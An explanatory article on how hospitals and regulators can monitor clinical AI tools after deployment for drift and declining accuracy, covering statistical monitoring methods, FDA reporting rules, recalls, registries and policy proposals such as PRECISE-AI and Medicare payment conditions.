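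It can also happen within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model at 24 hospitals as COVID-19 arrived. Daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, and the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Some alerts may have been useful, since COVID-19 can cause sepsis. But the University of Michigan's hospital turned the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts, according to Finlayson and colleagues (2021) in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*.

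Retraining a model when its data change can improve its performance. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicted deaths among about 143,000 adults at seven Toronto hospitals. They found harmful shifts in the data when laboratory tests, routes of admission or types of hospital changed. During the pandemic, a version retrained whenever they detected such a shift did better than the original.

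A tool can also stop being useful while remaining accurate. FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2* (2024), the record of an advisory committee meeting, describes a program at UC San Diego Health that looked for COVID-19 on chest X-rays. At first it influenced clinical decisions in 20% of cases. Once other tests for the virus improved, doctors no longer needed it, and the hospital stopped using it in 2020.

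### The case for recurring local validation

Such changes lead Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) to the conclusion in their title, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. They argue that external validation has become the main test of a tool before launch because studies of tools in use are rare, and that it is the wrong test. Researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the places where hospitals will use the tool. Passing on one or two of these datasets is weak evidence that a tool will work elsewhere or in a later year.

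Their argument is strongest for tools whose inputs reflect how a hospital runs as well as its patients' biology. They write that if a readmission score worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how, given the differences in patients, care and record-keeping. They also point out that Epic responded to criticism of its sepsis model by offering to tune it to each hospital, implicitly giving up on a single model for all of them.

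An alternative proposal is for each hospital to test a tool on its own past records, run it silently (without using its output in patient care), tune it with data from the silent trial, and then repeat the validation for as long as the tool is in use. Software companies already do this routinely with models outside medicine. Repeated local tests can also account for how staff use the tool, since two teams may respond differently to the same score.

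Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues agree in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) that one good result is not enough, because populations and measurements vary between places and over time. But "replaced" goes too far, because hospitals still need outside evidence. A hospital choosing between two products has no other evidence until it gets access to them, and a hospital with 16 sepsis cases a year needs other hospitals' results to interpret its own. Youssef and colleagues say that even a small amount of local data can help tune a model. That is true for a simple correction to predicted risks, but so little data can't show precisely how accurate the tuned model is. Their two-page letter also gives no schedule for repeating the test. Hospitals could sensibly repeat it at fixed intervals and after any change that could affect the tool, such as a software update,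 a new scanner or new treatment guidelines.

### What to record

Between full validations, a hospital can automatically monitor a tool for signs of trouble. To do this, it has to log the time of each prediction, the tool's version, the input values, any missing inputs, the score, whether an alert appeared, and what staff did next. It then links the log to the patient's outcome. Many systems save only the latest score, so the hospital can't later reconstruct what a nurse saw at a given time.

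| What the hospital tracks | Example for a sepsis score | When it is known | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of patients with no lactate result | Same day | A new relationship between the inputs and sepsis |
| Outputs | Share of patients who set off an alert | Same day | Alerts on the wrong patients, if the total is steady |
| Staff response | Share of alerts that led to an examination | Within days | Whether the response was right |
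| Calibration | Actual sepsis cases ÷ predicted cases | After the outcomes | Errors in opposite directions that cancel out |
| Accuracy | Sensitivity and positive predictive value | After the outcomes | Harm the tool prevented |

One common summary of a change in inputs or scores is the population stability index, which banks use to monitor credit scores. The analyst sorts patients into bands and adds up, over all the bands:

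(current share − original share) × ln(current share / original share)

Suppose 70% of patients originally had low scores, 20% medium and 10% high, and the shares are now 60%, 25% and 15%. The three terms are 0.015, 0.011 and 0.020, so the index is about 0.05. By a common rule of thumb, an index under 0.1 indicates a negligible change. But if high scores trigger alerts, the nurses now have 50% more alerts to answer. A hospital therefore needs to track the alert rate as well and set limits based on what its staff can handle.

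### How a chart raises an alarm

Any rate varies from month to month by chance. A control chart shows the range to expect. If a share *p* of patients normally set off an alert and the hospital has *n* patients a month, the usual limits are:

*p* ± 3 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

With 2,000 patients and a normal alert rate of 10%, the limits are about 8% and 12%, so a month at 13% would prompt someone to investigate. A single measure will fall outside such limits by chance about once in 370 months. A hospital that tracks 20 independent measures would therefore have a false alarm about every year and a half, which is manageable. If it tracked 20 measures for each of 50 tools, it would have two or three every month.

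Control charts are good at catching large, sudden changes. For small, lasting ones, a cumulative sum works better because it carries the evidence forward from one month to the next. To check whether a sepsis score underestimates risk, the analyst calculates each month:

New sum = old sum + actual cases − predicted cases − allowance

If the result is negative, the analyst resets it to zero. The allowance keeps small chance differences from building up. In the example below, the tool predicts 50 cases every month, the allowance is 5, and a sum above 20 raises an alarm.

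| Month | Actual cases | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 0 + 52 − 50 − 5 = −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 58 | 0 + 58 − 50 − 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 61 | 3 + 61 − 50 − 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 57 | 9 + 57 − 50 − 5 | 11 |
| 5 | 63 | 11 + 63 − 50 − 5 | 19 |
| 6 | 60 | 19 + 60 − 50 − 5 | 24: alarm |

No single month looks alarming. A control chart for the same counts would have an upper limit of about 71. If the true number of cases had risen to 60 a month, the cumulative sum would detect the increase after about five months on average, while the control chart would take more than a year. A lower alarm level would find problems sooner but cause more false alarms. The hospital would need a second sum to detect predicted risks that are too high.

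Neither method helps much where cases are rare. At a hospital with 16 sepsis cases a year, a 20% increase is about three extra cases, which no chart can quickly distinguish from chance. Such a hospital would do better to monitor the tool's inputs and alert rates, which draw on data from every patient, and to pool its outcome data with other hospitals.

### Who can switch the tool off

An alarm is useful only if somebody has to respond to it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, advises health systems to decide who has the authority to respond before they introduce a tool. The article separates three decisions that different people may make: overriding the tool for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and declaring it safe to use again.

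A hospital might let the charge nurse ignore any alert, let the IT manager on duty suspend a tool that gives every patient the same score, and let only the committee that approved the tool restart it. Staff could report a slower decline in performance, such as the one in the table, to that committee within a week. The hospital also needs the technical ability to turn the tool off, since a vendor that runs the software on its own servers may control that.

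Switching off a tool also has risks, because staff who have relied on an alarm for two years may have stopped doing the checks it replaced. Sometimes the hospital can fix the cause of the problem instead. Keith Dreyer of Mass General Brigham told the FDA's advisory committee that monitoring typically reveals when a change in scanner settings has made a tool less accurate, and that clinicians then restore the old settings or stop using the tool for that purpose.

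### Outcomes that arrive late

A hospital must wait a month to learn whether a patient was readmitted within a month, and perhaps a year to learn whether a spot on a scan was cancer. Until then, it can only measure how accurate the tool was for earlier patients. If a laboratory change in January makes a tool's one-year predictions unreliable, the hospital won't have full results for January's patients until the following January.

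Hospitals can use an earlier sign in place of the final outcome, such as a biopsy result instead of a death from cancer. This introduces errors if doctors order biopsies mainly for patients the tool flags, because cancers in other patients go undetected. ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI Frequently Asked Questions*, from a federal research program on monitoring, lets each team choose its own time window because the wait for an earlier sign varies by use. The program judges monitoring software by how quickly it detects a shift in the data.

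Watching a tool's inputs is faster than measuring its accuracy, but a hospital needs to do both because either can change without the other. For example, if doctors begin treating infections earlier, patients may arrive with the same vital signs as before but develop sepsis less often, which could change the accuracy of a tool that predicts sepsis. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore et al., 2024) examined chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 appeared. It found that performance was a poor guide to whether the images had changed, and that the ability to detect a change depended heavily on the number of images.

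### Outcomes that the tool changes

More seriously, a successful tool can look like a failing one. Suppose a readmission score flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra help, 40 of the 100 would return within a month, along with 90 of the other 900. After launch, nurses call every flagged patient, which prevents half of their readmissions.

| | Readmitted, flagged | Readmitted, not flagged | All readmissions | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
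|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | 40 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 130 | 40% | 31% |
| In use, calls work | 20 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 110 | 20% | 18% |
| In use, score has failed and calls do nothing | 20 of 100 | 110 of 900 | 130 | 20% | 15% |

In the second row, the score works as well as before and has helped 20 patients avoid readmission, but its positive predictive value has halved. In the third, it has become much worse at identifying patients at risk of readmission. A dashboard that showed only the positive predictive value couldn't distinguish the two cases. The total number of readmissions distinguishes them in this example, but in a real hospital that total also changes with the seasons, the mix of patients and the hospital's other activities.

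Correcting the predictions can then harm patients. If an analyst sees that only 20% of flagged patients return and halves their predicted risks, those patients may fall below the threshold and lose their calls, in which case 20 more of them will be readmitted. Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this kind of retraining with data on about 130,000 intensive care admissions at two health systems. When they retrained a model on data from a period when clinicians had acted on it, its specificity fell by between 9% and 39%, with sensitivity held at 90%.

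The cleanest way to measure a tool's accuracy once it is in use is to hide its output for a few randomly chosen patients and compare them with the rest. Few ethics committees would agree to this for a sepsis alarm that doctors believe saves lives. Random selection is easier to justify when staff can't help every flagged patient. If nurses have time to call only 80 of 100 flagged patients, the hospital can choose the 80 at random and use the other 20 to estimate the score's accuracy. With 20 such patients a month, a reasonably precise estimate would still take most of a year. If the hospital can't select patients at random, it can record which help each one received and try to adjust for it, but the adjustment will be wrong if nurses call the patients who worry them most.

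### Monitoring generative tools

To check an AI scribe or a program that drafts radiology reports, someone has to read the text and judge it, because there is no later outcome to compare it with. Dale Webster of Google told the FDA's committee in 2024 that this need for human judgement makes large-scale monitoring slow, costly and hard to automate, and suggested reviewing samples.

Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners, a large group of radiology practices, described one such review to the committee. A panel of radiologists read 3,000 reports whose conclusions a generative system had drafted. They found a clinically significant error in 4.8% of the drafts. Common errors were wrong numbers, the wrong side of the body, missed findings and irrelevant recommendations. After radiologists edited the drafts, clinically significant errors remained in 1% by one figure in the FDA minutes and 0.5% by another.

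Samples have to be fairly large to detect a change in the error rate. If clinicians review 200 drafts a month and find 10 serious errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 3% to 9%, so they could easily miss a large increase the next month. Reviewing 200 drafts takes about 33 hours at ten minutes each.

A cheaper method is to measure how much clinicians change each draft before signing it. But edits can fall because the drafts have improved or because tired clinicians have stopped reading them closely. Peter Elkin, a committee member, also warned that one clinician's correction isn't always right, and that a sound evaluation may need several experts or information about what later happened to the patient.

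Other language models could check AI-written radiology reports. The FDA is paying Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to develop a "jury" of models that evaluates these reports across 1 million exams, according to *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026). If this works, a hospital could check every report and focus its clinicians on the doubtful ones. The main risk is that the jury misses the same problems as the model that wrote the report, so clinicians would still need to read some of the reports that the jury passes.

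Generative tools can also change without any action by the hospital or vendor, because many depend on a general-purpose model that another company may update at any time. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA asks in its August 2026 discussion paper how device makers should detect such updates and evaluate their effects. A hospital can run a fixed set of test cases through the tool every week, which would reveal a sudden change even if the set is too small to measure overall quality. It should keep the cases private so that no developer can tune a model to them.

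### What the law requires after launch

When a tool is a medical device, a hospital's main duty is to report harm under 21 CFR part 803, which classifies hospitals as "device user facilities."

| Who reports | What | Deadline | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A death that a device may have caused or contributed to | 10 working days | The FDA and the maker |
| Hospital | A serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to | 10 working days | The maker, or the FDA if the maker is unknown |
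| Maker | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | 30 calendar days | The FDA |
| Maker | An event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public | 5 working days | The FDA |

Hospitals also send the FDA a yearly summary of their reports. They may report a malfunction that hurt nobody, but they don't have to. A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

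These duties work well for a pump that delivers ten times the right dose, because someone sees the failure and can connect it to the patient. A loss of accuracy is harder to notice. Suppose a sepsis alarm's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% at a hospital with 60 sepsis cases a month. The alarm now misses 24 patients a month instead of 12, but each miss looks like the ones the hospital accepted when it bought the tool. Staff may not even think of the alarm when it doesn't go off. The decline shows only in the rate of misses, which nobody has to report or even calculate.

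The duties also don't apply to software that doesn't meet the definition of a device, and the FDA doesn't plan to enforce its device requirements against some long-range risk scores that do. A hospital could see serious harm involving such software and have no federal duty to tell anyone about the software.

Device makers have wider duties under the FDA's quality rules, which require them to collect feedback, handle complaints and correct faulty products. But Lenz points out that the trigger for a new round of verification after release is a change in the design. A tool can drift because the hospital has changed, even if the design has not. An official told the advisory committee that the special controls for one authorised sepsis device include a plan for monitoring its performance after sale. The FDA can also order the maker of certain higher-risk devices to carry out a surveillance study,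 but this power applies product by product.

### What the reports and recalls contain

Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, examined 429 reports about AI devices. They judged that 108 (25%) described a problem that might involve the AI, and that another 148 (35%) contained too little information to tell. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined the reports on about 950 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2010 to 2023, and concluded that the present system can't properly assess whether such devices are safe and effective.

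The American Hospital Association wants AI-specific categories added to the form, which would make the existing reports easier to analyse. But problems that nobody has noticed would still go unreported, and the database would still lack the number of times hospitals used each tool, which is needed to calculate an error rate.

ECRI is trying to collect reports of incidents that the official system misses. It has extended its voluntary reporting network to AI and asks hospitals and clinicians to report any incident in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error or introduced a risk. It investigates the reports and shares its findings with whoever submitted them. The network can gather near misses because it isn't limited to serious injuries or to tools that legally count as medical devices, but it too depends on someone suspecting that the software played a part.

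In a recall, the maker corrects a product or removes it from use, usually voluntarily. For software, this often means an update. The maker generally has to tell the FDA within 10 working days if it acted to reduce a risk to health, and the FDA can order a recall in the most serious cases. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) summarises a study of the 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

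Recalls therefore catch some inaccurate devices. Early recalls probably involve mistakes in the product as sold more often than drift, which usually takes time to develop. The 43% figure may overstate the share of recalls that happen early, because the FDA had authorised many of these devices only recently and there had not been time for later recalls. The 94% of devices that were not recalled may include both accurate devices and ones that nobody has checked.

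A recall also suits a fault that every copy of a product shares. At the 2024 meeting, Thomas Radman asked what the FDA should do about a device that performs well at some sites and poorly at others, and whether poor results at one site should lead to a recall of the whole product. Dreyer suggested that the agency consider giving responsibilities to the organisations that deploy AI, because local data may be the cause. Under present law, a maker can fix its software and a hospital can stop using it, but neither has a general duty to check whether it still works at that hospital.

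### Who would watch under the proposals

| Proposal | Who would watch | With what data | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing quality rules, which device makers prefer | Makers | Complaints and device logs | Makers, and the FDA if they break the rules |
| FDA advisory committee's advice | Makers, hospitals and clinicians together | Local data compared with training data, errors, patients' outcomes | Makers and hospitals |
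| FDA discussion paper on generative devices | Mainly makers | Repeated benchmark tests, samples that clinicians review, signs of drift | Makers and the FDA |
| FDA contract with ECRI | ECRI and volunteer hospitals at first | Devices' performance in ordinary use | Not yet settled |
| National registry | A professional body | Tool results and clinicians' findings from many sites | Each hospital, after seeing its results |
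| PRECISE-AI | Software | Outcomes extracted from patients' records | The software, perhaps without human approval |
| Payment tied to monitoring | Hospitals, with Medicare checking | Whatever Medicare specifies | Medicare, by withholding money |

### The FDA's advisers and its request for comment

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee first met in November 2024. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) records the committee's advice on generative devices, much of which would also suit predictive tools. Members recommended automated audits that compare each site's data with the training data, and ways to return results to community hospitals, for example through registries. They also discussed having makers supply a device to a limited number of sites before selling it everywhere, which could expose faults while few patients are at risk.

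The committee wanted makers, health systems and clinicians to share responsibility. But an FDA official told the meeting that the agency's authority covers mainly the makers. To address this, Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego proposed giving the FDA more power to monitor devices after sale and creating a framework that would make hospitals responsible for local testing and monitoring. Thomas Maddox, a committee member, warned that heavier requirements could cut small and rural hospitals off from AI.

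In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), issued in September, the FDA asked how organisations measure AI devices in use, what data they rely on, what triggers a closer look, and how they respond when performance declines. The agency sought methods already working at scale and said it was not proposing a change in policy. AMIA, an association of health informatics professionals, supported continuous monitoring and combined reporting across institutions, according to its *Washington Download* (2025). The American Hospital Association suggested that makers' duties range from periodic revalidation to constant surveillance, depending on the device's class.

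Olympus, a device maker, shares AdvaMed's view that existing rules are enough. It says in RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* that manufacturers already collect and assess device logs and complaints. But complaints depend on users noticing a problem, and a log of scores doesn't include patient outcomes. Unless hospitals share those outcomes, manufacturers can follow all the quality rules and still miss drift.

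The request has so far led to research and more questions, including those in the August 2026 paper on generative devices. On December 3, ECRI (2026) announced that the agency had contracted it to monitor the real-world performance of AI devices. Schabacker had said in November that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop a way to measure devices over time, but he gave no timetable, budget or names of participants. The project could produce the common method that hospitals now lack, but its early results may be too favourable because hospitals that volunteer are likely to be better at monitoring than the rest.

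### Registries

A registry collects the same information from many hospitals and shows each how it compares with the others. The American College of Radiology runs one for imaging AI, called Assess-AI, which compares a tool's results with the radiologist's report and records details such as the scanner used. If a bleeding-detection tool's results matched radiologists' reports on 95% of scans nationally but 85% at one hospital, that hospital would have reason to investigate, and the scanner data might help it decide where to start.

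Agreement between the radiologist and the program doesn't prove that the program is accurate, because the radiologist may have seen its result first, and both may miss the same bleed. Registries suit radiology better than most fields because scans come in a standard format and a specialist reads nearly all of them. The organizers of a sepsis registry would first have to agree on a definition of sepsis. A professional body that runs a registry also cannot make a hospital join or stop using a tool, although an accreditor or insurer could require participation.

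### Software that corrects itself

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a federal agency that funds ambitious medical research, wants to automate these checks through a five-part program called PRECISE-AI. One group of researchers extracts each patient's true condition from the records. A second uses that information to monitor tools, find the causes of any decline in their performance and correct them. A third works on showing clinicians how uncertain a prediction is, a fourth works on sharing data between institutions, and a fifth independently checks the others' results.

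ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI* justifies the program by stating that no clinical AI model gets regular testing in use and that doctors notice a decline mainly by intuition. The first claim is too sweeping, since more than half of hospitals with predictive tools say they monitor most of them. The second may well be true of many hospitals whose monitoring is superficial.

Cheap automatic monitoring would help small hospitals most, because they lack analysts. Automatic correction is riskier. ARPA-H wants tools that can correct a decline in performance without human oversight. In the readmission example, such a tool would learn from data in which flagged patients seldom return, so it would lower their risk scores and end the calls that kept them at home. To avoid this, it would need data on who got a call and an estimate of what would have happened without one. If the tool is a device, each correction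 would also have to fall within a change control plan or go to the FDA. It would be safer to start with software that detects problems and proposes corrections for a person to approve.

### Payment tied to monitoring

Without a new device law, Medicare could make hospitals monitor AI by paying only those that submit data. It has done this for other technology, such as catheter-based aortic valve replacement, which it began covering in 2012 on the condition that hospitals took part in a national registry of the patients. A similar condition for an AI tool would bring in hospitals that would not volunteer.

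The FDA and Medicare are already trying a related exchange outside hospital wards. TEMPO, a pilot the FDA announced in December 2025, covers some digital devices for chronic conditions, so a sepsis alarm wouldn't qualify. Makers can supply these devices without the usual authorisation to providers in a new Medicare payment program, and in return must collect and report data on how the devices perform.

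Medicare doesn't pay separately for most hospital AI tools, so it can't withhold payment for them. It generally pays a fixed amount for a hospital stay, whether or not the hospital used a risk score. It could instead add AI monitoring to its quality reporting program, which gives hospitals a smaller annual payment increase if they don't submit the required data. The increase should depend on complete reporting, not on good results, because a hospital that loses income when its sepsis alarm performs badly has a reason to choose the definition of sepsis that makes the alarm look best.
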